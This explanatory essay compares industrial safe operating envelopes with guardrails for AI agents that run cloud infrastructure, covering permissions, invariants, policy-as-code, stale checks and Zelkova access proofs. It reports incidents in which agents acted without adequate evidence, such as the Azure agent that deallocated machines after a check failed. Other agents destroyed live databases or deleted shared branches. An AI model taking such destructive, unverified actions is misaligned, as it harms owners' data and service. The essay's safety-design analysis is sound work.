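# Safe operating envelopes for software infrastructure run by AI agents

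## What an operating envelope is and why software lacks an obvious one

A safe operating envelope is the range of conditions within which people can run a machine and still keep it from causing harm. Boilers, reactors and aircraft all have one. A pressure vessel, a closed container that holds steam or gas well above outside air pressure, has the simplest envelope because operators can judge its safety almost entirely from one number, the pressure inside.

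Every pressure vessel will burst at some pressure. The designers set a lower figure, the maximum allowable working pressure, and the builders fit a gauge and a relief valve. In the common form of the valve, a spring holds a disc shut until the steam pushes harder than the spring. The disc then lifts and steam escapes until the pressure has fallen. The US Coast Guard's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Pressure-Relief Devices* (2011), require the valve to open at or below the working pressure. They also require the relief devices to stop the pressure from rising more than 10% above it, or 20% where a fire is heating the vessel. In Britain, *The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000* (2000) forbid anyone to run such a system before establishing its "safe operating limits", defined as the limits, with a margin of safety built in, beyond which the system is liable to fail.

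This arrangement works well because the valve responds only to pressure. It opens whether a stuck burner or a careless operator caused the rise, so nobody has to list the possible mistakes in advance. Inspectors who follow the National Board's *Pressure Relief Devices*, an American guide, treat the valve as the last line of defence, which must vent the excess pressure even if every other control has failed.

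### From safe states to an envelope

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, defines an operating envelope in terms of a machine's *state*, the list of values that affect what happens to it next. The envelope has to be smaller than S, the set of all states that do no harm, because some of those states lead unavoidably to harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is in S, but no driver can prevent the crash.

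The envelope E is therefore a smaller set inside S. From every state in E, some available action has to keep the machine in S, and has to go on doing so indefinitely. The usual way to write this is to require that the action lead back into E:

$$E \subseteq S, \qquad \text{and for every } x \in E \text{ there is an available action } u \text{ with } F(x,u) \in E$$

Here F(x,u) is the state that follows when the operator takes action u in state x. Because the new state is also in E, the operator again has an action that keeps the machine in E. Control theorists call such a set *control invariant*, and they call the largest one inside S the *viability kernel*. *SafeSpace* (2026), a control-theory paper, points out that the S a problem supplies is generally not control invariant, so designers have to find the kernel.

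For the car, finding E takes only school physics. Suppose the brakes can reduce its speed by at most 1 metre per second each second. A car at speed v then needs v²/2 metres to stop, so at distance d from the wall, E contains speeds up to √(2d). Eight metres away, the limit is 4 metres per second. A car doing 5 at that distance needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it will crash even though its position still breaks no rule.

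Hobbs and colleagues use E to split control between two controllers, an arrangement they call run time assurance. One controller, which may be a person or a neural network, pursues the goal. A second, much simpler one monitors the state and takes over just before the machine leaves E. The safety argument depends only on the second controller, so it holds whatever the first one does. Their main example is the F-16's automatic system for avoiding the ground. It continually projects a single fixed recovery, a roll to wings level and a 5g pull-up, and flies that recovery when the projected path would meet the terrain. Its designers wanted it to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, late enough that an alert pilot would already have pulled up. An envelope can be too small as well as too large, because a small one triggers needless pull-ups, and one pilot warned that a single needless pull-up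 would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

The definition implies four requirements, which also serve as tests of any proposed envelope. The state variables must be measurable, so that someone can tell whether the machine is in E. The limits of E must be known. They must be far enough from harm that reaching them gives warning while there is still time to act. And there must be a safe fallback action.

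US law on nuclear reactors contains all four. Under *Technical specifications* in the Code of Federal Regulations, each licence sets safety limits on "important process variables". Automatic protection has to correct an abnormal situation before the variable reaches its limit, and if the variable passes the limit anyway, the operator must shut the reactor down. The limits come from calculation. In an example from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, a safety analysis assumes a coolant pressure of at most 1,325 pounds per square inch above atmospheric, and that figure becomes the plant's limit. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires written safe upper and lower limits for chemical processes, covering variables such as temperature and flow, and an evaluation of the consequences of deviating from them.

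A proposal can pass some of these four tests and fail others. Operators who can measure a quantity but don't know its safe limit can't tell when to act, and if they know the limit but have no fallback, they can only watch the system cross it. Cloud engineers have several partial answers, including proofs about who can reach what, checks on network configurations, numerical service targets, previews of changes, and ways to contain or undo mistakes. It is useful to ask which of the four tests each one passes.

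### A small online shop and its agent

Suppose an online shop sells kettles. Its website runs on two *servers*, computers rented from a cloud provider. A *database* on a third machine stores the stock, customer and order records. *Network rules* determine which machines may connect to each other. The public can reach the web servers, but only the web servers can reach the database. *Permissions* determine what each person or program may do, so the accountant can read orders but cannot delete a server.

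The shop's engineers never touch the machines. They send instructions to the provider's *control plane*, the part of the platform that accepts configuration and commands, as opposed to the part that serves customers' requests. Mostly they do not type these commands one by one either. They keep the configuration as text files that describe the servers, rules and permissions they want, and a tool compares the files with what exists and issues the commands that remove the difference. One rule in the files might look like this:

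```
allow connections to database
  from: 10.0.1.0/24
  port: 5432
```

The first value is the block of 256 network addresses that the shop gives its own servers. The second is the port number on which the database listens.

An *infrastructure agent* is an AI system that reads the state of such a set-up and issues commands that change it. Microsoft sells one, the Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running). Microsoft says the agent works from a customer's source code, logs and measurements as well as the state of the infrastructure, and can run any operation that a person can run from the platform's command line. The customer chooses whether the agent may only read, may propose actions for a person to approve, or may act alone.

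In a demonstration from February 2026, Microsoft ran this agent on a web application and database much like the shop's. Monitoring software tested the application's health every minute and raised an alert when the test failed. The agent investigated the alert and found that the database was refusing connections from the public network. After a person clicked to approve, the agent switched that access back on and added a firewall rule. In a second case, it traced a machine's overload to runaway processes and killed them.

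*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in network and cloud operations, describes a more careful version of the same job. When a service slows down after a routine release, the agent looks up recent changes and the service's owners, then runs a few queries chosen to separate the likely causes. It proposes a remedy, such as switching off a new feature. Before the remedy takes effect everywhere, it has to pass policy checks and a trial on a small share of the system, with triggers that reverse it if things get worse.

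Microsoft advertises that the agent may respond to the same symptom by restarting a server in one case and adding capacity in another, whereas an ordinary script would restart the server every time. This flexibility also means that nobody can list the agent's actions in advance, which is when a safeguard like a relief valve is useful.

### The shop against the four tests

The first difficulty is measurement. If the shop has 200 on/off settings, and a real one has far more, the settings alone can be in about 10^60 different states. Operators can monitor processor load, the time a page takes to appear, and the share of requests that fail, but these gauges can miss a dangerous change. If somebody widens the address block in the rule above until strangers can reach the database, the gauges will still read normal while the customer records are open to theft.

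Getting warning of a failure is harder still. Steam pressure passes through every intermediate value before it reaches the bursting point, but changing the port in the rule from 5432 to 5433 cuts the web servers off from the database, with no intermediate setting at which orders merely slow down. Parnas (1985) gave this as a basic reason why software is less reliable than the products of older engineering. He wrote *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* on resigning from a panel on computing for missile defence, to explain why nobody could trust the software. He argued that a system described by continuous functions has no hidden surprises, because small changes in its inputs cause small changes in its outputs. An engineer who keeps every component within its normal range can therefore rely on the mathematics. Software moves between discrete states, so it lacks this continuity. Computer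 hardware does too, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively, and software has no comparable repetition.

Dijkstra (1992) proved in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable* that changing the scale of measurement cannot restore the continuity without giving up most of the values a memory can store. His proof counts flipping one bit as the smallest possible change and assumes that each flip moves the stored value by at most 1. Any content of an n-bit memory can become any other in at most n flips, so no two values can be more than n apart. On the ordinary number scale that leaves room only for the values 0 to n, whereas n bits can store 2^n values. With 32 bits, that is 33 values instead of more than four billion. Using the full range therefore requires some bits that change the value by a large amount when flipped. Similarly, one-character edits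 to the shop's address block can have very different effects, since changing /24 to /23 doubles the 256 addresses to 512, while deleting the 2 to leave /4 admits about 268 million.

The argument does not cover everything in the shop. Disks fill gradually and pages slow down as customers arrive, so for these an engineer can set an alarm below the danger point. (Even here there is a catch, since an overload can sustain itself after its cause has gone.)

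Limits are hard to set for the shop because it keeps changing. The steel of a pressure vessel determines its bursting pressure, which will be much the same next month, but the shop's engineers add a payment company one week and a second warehouse the next. The shop's purposes can change too, so a database that had to be private may later have to give a delivery partner access. Physical plant also changes, and the British regulations allow for this. An examiner can require new operating limits, and an employer whose staff repair a vessel must make sure the work does not impair its protective devices. But examinations happen at set intervals, and the shop would need one at every change.

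A reactor operator can shut down as a fallback. Shutting down the shop would stop its sales, and shutting down a hospital's records or a payment network would be much worse. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same difficulty in aviation. A car can stop in a safe place but an aeroplane cannot, so designers may give the aeroplane a circle in which it can loiter safely. The shop has the same problem, and its closest equivalent to a loiter circle is probably last week's working configuration, provided that it still fits this week's data. But the command to restore that configuration has to go through the control plane, which may be the part that has broken. The Coast Guard's rules guard against this kind of dependence by requiring plain spring-loaded valves, and they allow other designs only if those still open when an essential auxiliary part fails.

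### Invariants and permissions

Software engineers can describe safe states without a gauge by using an *invariant*, a statement about a system that must be true in every state it reaches. *What is an Invariant?* (matklad, 2023) explains that invariants are powerful because they compress the description of a system by removing time from it. For the shop, one invariant might be that no machine outside the shop can connect to the database. If this is true today and no change the system accepts can make it false, an engineer knows it will always hold without tracing every possible history of the shop.

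That is the same reasoning as the reasoning behind E, in different terms. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard control-theory text, defines safety as never leaving a chosen set of states. A numeric limit, such as "the pressure is below the limit", is one kind of invariant.

An invariant is a property of states, and a permission is a rule about actions. A boiler's relief valve enforces an invariant, while a lock on the boiler-room door enforces a permission. In Microsoft's cloud, Azure Policy examines the properties of resources regardless of who changed them, according to Microsoft, while role-based access control governs what each user may do. Azure Policy can also block certain actions. Permissions are easy to check because the platform needs to look only at the request. But permission to edit network rules allows disastrous edits as well as good ones. Withholding it may not protect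 the database either, because an agent that can create servers might place a publicly reachable one inside the trusted address block, and strangers who took over that server could connect to the database from there. Checking the invariant would catch both the bad edit and the misplaced server, but the platform would have to work out what state each change leads to.

Discussions of AI agents often conflate limits on the agent with limits on the system it operates. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent's "operational envelope" as a combination that includes the actions it may take, the subjects it may reason about and the invariants that must hold whenever it runs. These are limits on the agent, whereas a vessel's envelope limits the vessel, whoever operates it. Whether to bound agents by their permissions or by the outcomes of their actions is a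 separate dispute.

### No envelope, or part of one

Some experienced engineers doubt that software can have even a partial envelope. Lorin Hochstein argues in *The problem with invariants is that they change over time* (2024), on his blog Surfing Complexity, that systems always change in ways their builders could not foresee, and that a change in one place can falsify an unwritten assumption in distant code. His example is a piece of code that assumed any memory lent to it would lie in a single region. The code became wrong, without anybody editing it, when a colleague changed how the system packed its programs into memory. He calls implicit invariants "time bombs" and writes that nobody can enforce a rule that nobody has stated. In another post, *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, he counts as unavoidable risks both the unusual changes that engineers make to relieve a problem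 and the added complexity of the subsystems they build for reliability. If he is right, the fallback action is itself a source of failures.

One reader of the 2024 post disputed its premise, arguing that engineers can specify a small module completely and then leave it alone, and that languages such as Ada let them state invariants explicitly. Another reader favoured tests for known invariants and doubted that anybody could write software that is both useful and perfect. Work on networks gives more reason for optimism. In 1985 Parnas named mathematical logic as the possible substitute for continuous mathematics, but found it unproven in practice. Bilal and colleagues now describe mature methods for checking whether a network change would violate an invariant or cut off a connection, and they want every agent's changes to pass such checks, with no means of bypassing them. They report fairly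 strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act in a closed loop. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) assumes that agents will sometimes fail, because their behaviour is partly random. It recommends limits on their access, checks against policy, and ordinary human controls that stay available throughout.

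The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because Hochstein's argument is about unwritten assumptions and the optimists' successes involve written ones. A team could enforce five written invariants perfectly and still have an outage because of a sixth that nobody had thought of. The value of a partial envelope therefore depends on how much of the possible harm is covered by invariants that engineers can write and check. That share must differ a good deal between, for example, access to a database and the behaviour of a whole platform under load.

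Control theory also offers a way to cope with a system that keeps changing. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between computing the whole of E beforehand, which becomes intractable for large systems, and testing one state at a time by simulating the fallback action from that state and checking whether the path stays in S. When the system changes, the engineers update the simulation and do not have to recompute E. However, the test then depends entirely on the simulation's forecast, which becomes less reliable the longer the fallback takes.

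## Why the same command can be routine or disastrous

The simplest bound on an infrastructure agent is a list of the commands it may run and the commands it may not. The kettle shop could let its agent read logs and restart web servers, and forbid it to delete a database. Like any permission, an entry on such a list concerns only the action u, whereas the envelope E depends on the state x as well. A command is safe without further questions only if it keeps the system inside the envelope from every state the envelope contains:

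$$F(x,u) \in E \quad \text{for every } x \in E$$

Reading a log is acceptable whatever state the system is in, and publishing the customer table on the open web is always wrong. But restarting, resizing, deleting and shutting down make up most of what a company wants an agent to do, and they are right in some states and wrong in others. A fixed list that always allows or always forbids these commands will therefore be wrong part of the time.

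### Shutting down one machine

Cloud providers let a customer *deallocate* a rented machine, which shuts it down and returns the hardware so that the customer stops paying for it. Suppose the shop has a fourth machine, a test server where the engineers try out changes. Deallocating it every evening saves money, but running the same command on the database server would close the shop. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SABER*, a benchmark of AI agents that write and run code, that resetting a database is likewise routine in development and can be catastrophic in production, the system that real customers use. Each of the benchmark's 716 tasks has its own patterns of harmful commands, rather than one list for all tasks, alongside general checks for damage to the resulting state.

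The effect of a command also depends on when it runs. At four in the morning one web server can handle the shop's visitors, so deallocating the other does no harm, but on the busiest shopping day of the year it might bring the site down. *AI in SRE*, a Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, makes the same point about taking a site out of service, which is normally low-risk but high-risk at a regional peak. The effect also depends on what others are doing at the time. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a service that runs on three machines and needs two of them. Two agents each get approval to take a different machine out of service. Each approval is reasonable when it is granted, but together they leave only one machine running, which breaks the service.

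Evidence is harder to see because the result of an action doesn't show whether the agent had any. Suppose the test server is idle and nobody needs it. Deallocating it leaves the system in the same state whether the agent confirmed this or assumed it, but the agent that confirmed it was right to act, while the other made a lucky guess. An agent sees only readings, which are compatible with a set of possible states, and it has good grounds to act only if the action is safe from every state in that set. Each check that passes makes the set smaller.

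The same command can be right or wrong depending on the owner's goal, even when the target, timing and evidence are the same. If an intruder has broken into the test server, an owner who mainly wants the intruder out will want to shut the server down at once. An owner who wants to know how the intruder got in may prefer to keep it running, because shutting it down erases its memory.

### The Azure agent that lost its logs

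On 21 August 2026 Microsoft described a case of "Right authority, wrong action," in which its Azure SRE Agent was allowed to act but lacked evidence that the action was safe. Microsoft had instructed the agent to deallocate virtual machines (rented machines that share physical hardware) after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent remembered a similar situation in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead.

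The remembered case was some evidence that the deallocation would be safe. An engineer who had shut down a hundred similar machines without trouble would also feel fairly confident about the next one. But past cases show only what is usually true of such machines, and safety checks exist to catch the unusual one, which looks like the others until a check fails. Whether or not the deallocation did any damage, the agent had no way to know beforehand that it would be safe.

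Microsoft concluded that approval should apply to an operation together with its target and evidence, rather than to the command alone. Restarting a machine differs from deallocating it, and a disposable test machine differs from one that production depends on. A host proven unresponsive also differs from one whose check is missing or was made up by the model. In Microsoft's design, a separate guard outside the agent's own reasoning scores each proposed action on all three. Low-risk actions with current evidence go ahead. If the target is critical or the evidence is insufficient, the action waits for a person.

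This is much closer to an envelope than a list is, because the guard has to check the state of the system and treat a failed gauge as a reason not to act. Microsoft is still building the guard and calls it the least settled part of its design. The rule accounts for timing only by requiring current evidence, and it doesn't consider the command's purpose.

### A live database in the test field

A command can hit the wrong target even if it doesn't sound dangerous. *Incident 1676* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes a coding agent that reportedly reset a personal website's live database on 28 July 2026. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The developer wrote on Reddit that they had decided to try Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting the model run commands, and that it wiped the entire database within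 ten minutes. They added that the weaker models they had used to build the site had never done this.

*База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report titled with the agent's own message, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame," gives more of the developer's story. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to that structure, and ran a command that compares two versions of it. For this, Prisma can use a scratch copy called a *shadow database*, which it empties before replaying the project's recorded history of changes. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's.

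Prisma therefore reset all 22 tables and rebuilt them from an outdated history. This deleted nearly 130 of the site's main records, along with users, reviews and likes. The tables for blog posts and access keys were not rebuilt because the old history did not include them. Backups held only part of the data. The developer could recover or rebuild most of the content from them and from copies elsewhere, but had to reconstruct the site and refill the database.

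The case rests on one developer's account, though the mechanism is well documented. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for the company that makes Prisma, confirms that the tool wipes a shadow database at the start of every run without asking, and that its manual could only warn users not to enter the real database's address. A list that banned "drop", "reset" and "delete" would have let this command through, because its job is to compare. Antipov's article recommends that a person confirm every command in Prisma's migration family, which would have caught the mistake but would also interrupt every harmless comparison.

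Hu and colleagues tested 13 models available in early 2026. In 241 of their tasks, the user's request is reasonable in itself, but a readme file, code comment or setting in the workspace indicates that carrying it out directly would be unsafe. Excluding runs in which the models made no progress, they did harm in 82.5% of runs on these tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did harm in 63.1%. The researchers kept only tasks with a detectable hazard, so the figures do not estimate how often agents cause damage in ordinary work. They do suggest that writing a warning where an agent can read it is a weak safeguard.

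### Facts that go stale

A check can be correct and still be out of date by the time somebody acts on it. Programmers call this problem *time of check to time of use*, and it caused a large outage in October 2025 that involved no AI agent. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, explains in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* how its database service lost its address. Customers reach the service by a name, which the internet's address system turns into the locations of particular machines. One program keeps writing new plans for where the name should lead, and three independent copies of a second program apply them. Before applying a plan, each copy checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

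On the night of 19 October, one copy ran unusually slowly. While it was retrying, another copy applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, relying on an earlier check that was no longer valid, and the clean-up deleted the old plan. As a result, the name no longer pointed to any address. The automation could not repair this, so engineers corrected the record by hand, and customers regained their connections almost three hours after the trouble began.

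A guard that refuses any action if something has changed since the check will also block safe work, because many changes are irrelevant to the action. If it keeps doing so, people will be tempted to switch it off, as the F-16 pilot warned about needless pull-ups. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how much safe work such guards block.

Their experiment pairs a harmful change with a harmless one. In one pair, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and proposes to promote it, or put it into use. Before the promotion takes effect, the validation fails in the harmful case, while in the harmless case somebody updates an audit field. Both changes raise the version number on the snapshot's record from 17 to 18, so checking that number alone cannot distinguish them. The researchers built such pairs for sixteen operations, including restarting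 a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting an approved role. They ran them on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and made each change occur between the agent's check and its write.

With no guard, 45.5% of attempts ended in an unsafe write. These were all the attempts where the researchers had introduced a harmful change. Checking first and then writing in a separate step produced the same rate. The researchers then compared three guards that check at the moment of the write. None allowed an unsafe write in the cases it was designed for, but they differed greatly in what else they blocked.

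| Guard | What it checks at the moment of writing | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unforeseen hazards it missed, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | Has a system-wide change counter moved? | 100% | 2 |
| Version | Has this record changed? | 80% | 2 |
| Predicate | Do the stated safety conditions still hold? | 0% | 5 |

The 80% reflects the experiment's design. A version guard blocks whenever the record changes, and four-fifths of the harmless changes in the experiment were designed to touch the record. That share would differ in other systems. In a second test, sixteen other programs made changes at random times. As the harmless share of those changes rose from 10% to 70%, the proportion of all attempts that the version guard blocked needlessly rose from 4.8% to 45.5%. Forcing changes into the gap also exaggerates the danger of checking first. When the timing was random, checking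 first led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. However, the gap in that test was short, and Amazon's slow program shows that it can be longer.

A predicate guard blocks only the hazards its conditions cover. The last column of the table shows five hazards deliberately left out of the stated conditions, such as an approval that expires or a new job that starts using a file the agent is about to delete. The predicate guard let all five through. The cruder guards caught three of them because those three changed the record, so crude guards can be useful against hazards nobody has listed.

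Adding the missing condition is not always enough either. When the researchers added "no job refers to this file", the guard caught existing references but missed every reference that a job was recording during the deletion. They solved that only by making both programs take the same lock first, so that one had to wait for the other. Such a guard is therefore reliable only if everything else that can change the facts it checks also takes the lock.

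It also matters whether the model or the surrounding software records the version number that was read. In one variant the model supplied the number, and unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions across three small models. One of the three, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the changed record, and the guard allowed the write. When the surrounding software recorded the number instead, there were no unsafe writes.

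### Writing the context into the rule

A defender of lists can reply that they only need to be longer, with the context written in as conditions. Engineers do write such rules, in languages that a machine evaluates before the platform accepts a change, and they call the practice *policy-as-code*. For the shop, one might look like this:

```
allow deallocate machine
  when environment label is "test"
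  and  time is between 20:00 and 06:00
  and  no incident is open
  and  all 5 safety checks passed in the last 60 seconds
```

This rule is an improvement because some system records each of these facts, so a machine can evaluate the rule without understanding anything. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google's risk check considers the time of day, active incidents and deployments in progress, among other things. The rule's last line would have stopped the Azure agent, because the required check never ran and so had not passed. If the platform evaluates the whole rule as it carries out the command, the rule works as a predicate guard, with the same strengths and the same failure to cover anything nobody wrote down.

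The label is the weakest of the four conditions because it doesn't change when the fact it stands for, that nobody needs this machine, stops being true. In the July case, the shadow-database field worked as a label meaning "disposable", and the agent attached it to the live database. A better condition tests the target itself. According to Madden, Prisma 8, the tool's new version, stores a marker in each database for the version of its structure, and runs a planned change only if the marker matches the plan's starting point. He says this stops a change from running when somebody has supplied the wrong address. It often will, but if the test and live databases are at the same version, their markers match, and a change meant for one will run on the other.

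The requester's intent is a different sort of condition. Suppose the shop has two test servers, and at eleven at night the owner writes, "We're done with the test server, shut it down." One holds a design the shop rejected last week, and the other holds a site that a delivery partner will start looking at at eight the next morning. Both servers are labeled "test", both are idle and pass all five checks, and no incident is open. The rule permits the agent to shut down either one, but the owner meant only one of them.

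Engineers could add a condition for scheduled demonstrations, if somebody keeps a calendar that the rule can use. They could also add conditions for any other reasons they think of to keep a machine. But no condition on the machines can determine which one the owner meant, because the system doesn't record that.

One partial remedy is to make a person approve the full command, including the machine's name. This helps if the person reads the name and knows what the machine is for. He and Yu's KedgeFlow ties a signed permission to one action on one target, so an agent cannot use it for anything else. KedgeFlow does not correct a bad decision to approve, and it authorised an undesirable change when He and Yu gave it a deliberately permissive policy.

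Another remedy is to have a second model judge whether an action fits what the user wanted. Anthropic built this into Claude Code after internal incidents in which a model deleted branches of shared code because it had misread an instruction, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic warns that the second model may still allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous or if it has too little information about the environment. Simon Willison, a programmer who doubts that such judgements can replace fixed restrictions, quoted this warning in March 2026.

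In the shop's case, the agent could settle the matter in seconds by asking the owner, but it has to notice that there is something to ask. Hu and colleagues traced 47.7% of the harmful runs in their benchmark to the model misunderstanding the task, nearly twice the share in which it followed malicious instructions hidden in the workspace.

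## Proving limits on who can access what

The shop's cloud platform decides every request by checking its *access policies*, written rules about which people and programs may perform which actions on which resources. It therefore has a complete record of who may do what, which a program can examine in full, but no record of which test server the owner meant.

### How allow and deny rules combine

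In Amazon's cloud, a policy is a list of statements. Each has an effect (allow or deny), a *principal* (the person or program making the request), an action and a resource. It may also have conditions, such as the network address the request must come from. The platform refuses a request unless at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does, regardless of the order of the statements.

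Suppose the shop stores files in a *bucket*, Amazon's name for a storage container. Product photos go in one folder and invoices in another. The shop's policy, which can be called the folder policy, has two statements, where the asterisk stands for any run of characters:

```
allow  anyone      read  photos/*
allow  accountant  read  invoices/*
```

The owner asks an agent to make sure customers can't read invoices. The agent replaces the folder policy with a blanket policy:

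```
allow  anyone     read  *
deny   customers  read  invoices/*
```

Customers now cannot read invoices, as the owner asked, but couriers, suppliers and strangers can. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes the same mistake at a university. A course's bucket is open to everybody, and a deny statement blocks students from the exam answers, but anyone who is not a student can still read them.

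Conditions make policies even harder to read. Backes and colleagues give two versions of a message queue policy. Both let any principal send messages on the condition that the message comes from a particular source. The versions differ only in a prefix on the condition's operator. With the prefix, the condition also holds when a request gives no source, so anybody can write to the queue by omitting it. An engineer cannot check such a policy one statement at a time, because any deny statement can remove part of what any allow statement grants.

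### Checking one request or one change

In the usual form of policy-as-code, the platform checks each request against the rules as it arrives and gives an exact answer for that request. Engineers can test a policy the same way, but they learn only about the requests they try. Someone who tested the blanket policy as a customer and then as the accountant would see a refusal and then a success, both correct.

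Policy-as-code can also examine a planned change before the platform accepts it. A simple rule might reject any storage policy that contains the word "anyone". According to Backes and colleagues, some of Amazon's customers wrote similar checks that look for suspicious patterns in a policy's text. This rule would reject the blanket policy, but also the folder policy, whose public photos are harmless. If the engineers relaxed it to accept "anyone" whenever a condition is attached, it would accept the policy for the message queue that anybody can write to. These checks fail because they examine how a policy is written, while the danger depends on which requests it allows.

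That set is too large to list, since the source address alone can take more than four billion values. But a short formula can describe it, and a program can analyze the formula.

### How Zelkova proves a limit

Amazon's tool for this is called Zelkova. It represents a request by a few variables: p for the principal, a for the action, r for the resource, and others for conditions. Each statement becomes a formula that is true for exactly the requests the statement matches. If the allow statements are A₁, A₂ and so on, and the deny statements are D₁, D₂ and so on, the whole policy becomes

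$$P = (A_1 \lor A_2 \lor \dots) \land \lnot (D_1 \lor D_2 \lor \dots)$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". P is true for a request if the policy grants it.

The question also has to become a formula. In Zelkova, users write it as a second policy Q, a reference that allows everything they are willing to tolerate. The shop's limit is that nobody but the accountant may read invoices. Q therefore allows any request that is not a read, or does not concern invoices, or comes from the accountant:

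$$Q = (a \neq \text{read}) \lor (r \notin \text{invoices/*}) \lor (p = \text{accountant})$$

The policy P stays within the limit Q if Q allows every request that P allows. Zelkova checks this by searching for a request that P allows but Q does not, which would make the formula P ∧ ¬Q true. It passes that formula to an *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver*, a program that takes a formula about text, numbers and bits and either finds values that make it true or establishes that none exist.

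For the folder policy, an exception would have to satisfy

$$a = \text{read} \;\land\; r \in \text{invoices/*} \;\land\; p \neq \text{accountant} \;\land\; \big[\, r \in \text{photos/*} \;\lor\; (p = \text{accountant} \land r \in \text{invoices/*}) \,\big]$$

The expression in brackets is true only if a file name begins with both "photos/" and "invoices/", or if a principal both is and is not the accountant. Neither is possible, so the policy stays within the limit. This holds for every principal and every file name, including ones that do not exist yet, although the solver has not tried any of them individually.

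For the blanket policy, the same steps leave a much weaker formula:

$$a = \text{read} \;\land\; r \in \text{invoices/*} \;\land\; p \neq \text{accountant} \;\land\; p \neq \text{customer}$$

The solver can easily satisfy this, for example with a courier reading invoices/1041.pdf, so the answer is no. The courier's request is a *counterexample*, which the engineer can use to see what is wrong. When Amazon's researchers described Zelkova in 2018, it did not show users the offending request, and they listed doing so as future work.

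The method also works on network addresses, by comparing the bits that each block fixes. It would catch the slip from /24 to /23 in the shop's address block, and could give 10.0.0.7 as an example of an address that only the wider block admits.

An agent could satisfy Q by denying every request. The shop therefore also needs a lower limit, a policy R listing the requests that must succeed, such as the accountant reading invoices. The solver then looks for a request that R allows and P denies. One of Amazon's security services uses Zelkova this way to confirm that a customer's policy gives the service the permissions it needs.

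These questions can be very hard in theory, because wildcards make the problem *PSPACE-complete*, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of one million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. Zelkova runs several solvers at once and takes whichever answer comes first. Amazon wrote one of them itself because two standard solvers could not handle certain patterns with several wildcards. In a million checks where a matching request existed, Amazon's own solver was the fastest only 525 times, but such cases will come up regularly in a service that receives millions of questions a day.

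### Who writes the reference policy

Over about five years, Amazon's use of these solvers grew from roughly a thousand calls a day to a billion by 2022. The developers credit better solvers in part, but attribute much of the growth to users no longer having to write a reference policy. Writing one takes a lot of work in advance and yields only a yes or no, without showing whether the reference itself was right, so few people will do it for every bucket they own.

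Amazon's simplest remedy was to supply ready-made reference policies for a few limits that almost everyone wants, mainly that a resource should not be public. If a storage bucket has the blocking feature switched on, the storage service checks that a new policy would not make the bucket public before accepting it.

Even "public" needs a definition, because many address blocks lie between a policy that lets anyone in and one that admits a single office address. Amazon's storage service treats a policy as public if it admits a block of ordinary internet addresses wider than a /8, which contains about 16.8 million addresses. By this definition, the slip in the shop's rule from /24 to /4 would make the policy public, but opening the invoices to a block of eight million strangers' addresses would not. The designers of a boiler can derive its working pressure from the pressure at which the steel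 fails, but no theorem favours /8 over /9, so somebody had to choose the threshold.

The other remedy is a service called IAM Access Analyzer, which reports who has access and lets a person decide whether they should, rather than checking whether the policy is correct. For example, a policy might allow requests from network A or B, allow requests from organisation 2, and deny requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. The tool condenses this policy into three findings: access from network A, access by organisation 2, and access from network B by organisation 1. The second finding is slightly too broad, because the policy denies requests from organisation 2 that come from network B. The developers accepted this to keep the findings short and free of "unless" clauses. The findings never leave out a request that the policy allows.

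To produce the list, the tool starts with a very broad description of requests. If the policy allows some request that no narrower description would cover, the tool reports the broad one. Otherwise it uses the values in the policy to split the description into narrower ones and repeats the check on those. Users also declare a *zone of trust*, normally their own account or organisation, so that the list includes only outsiders. For the blanket policy, the owner would see that anyone can read the shop's files, and most owners would recognise the mistake even if they had never written a rule against it.

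Checks like these come close to the control theorists' envelope. Suppose the shop's current policy satisfies Q, and the platform accepts a replacement only after proving that it satisfies Q too. If the proof fails, the old policy stays in force. The shop therefore never leaves the set of acceptable policies, and it doesn't need a gauge that rises gradually, because the check comes before the new policy takes effect. But the meaning of the words in the policy can still change. If somebody adds a new agent to the accountant's group, more programs can read the invoices even though the policy's text is the same.

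Refusing access can also cause harm. Amazon stops a solver after 30 seconds, and if none has returned a result by then, the storage service treats the bucket as public and blocks access. This guards against leaks. But when Amazon tested a new version of one solver, it solved some questions that the old version could not and timed out on others that the old version had handled. If Amazon had replaced the old version, some customers would have lost access to their own files despite changing nothing. The developers give the example of a smart lock that depends on such a check and stops opening its owner's front door. To avoid this, Amazon kept the old solver running beside the new one.

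### Cedar and the tool calls of AI agents

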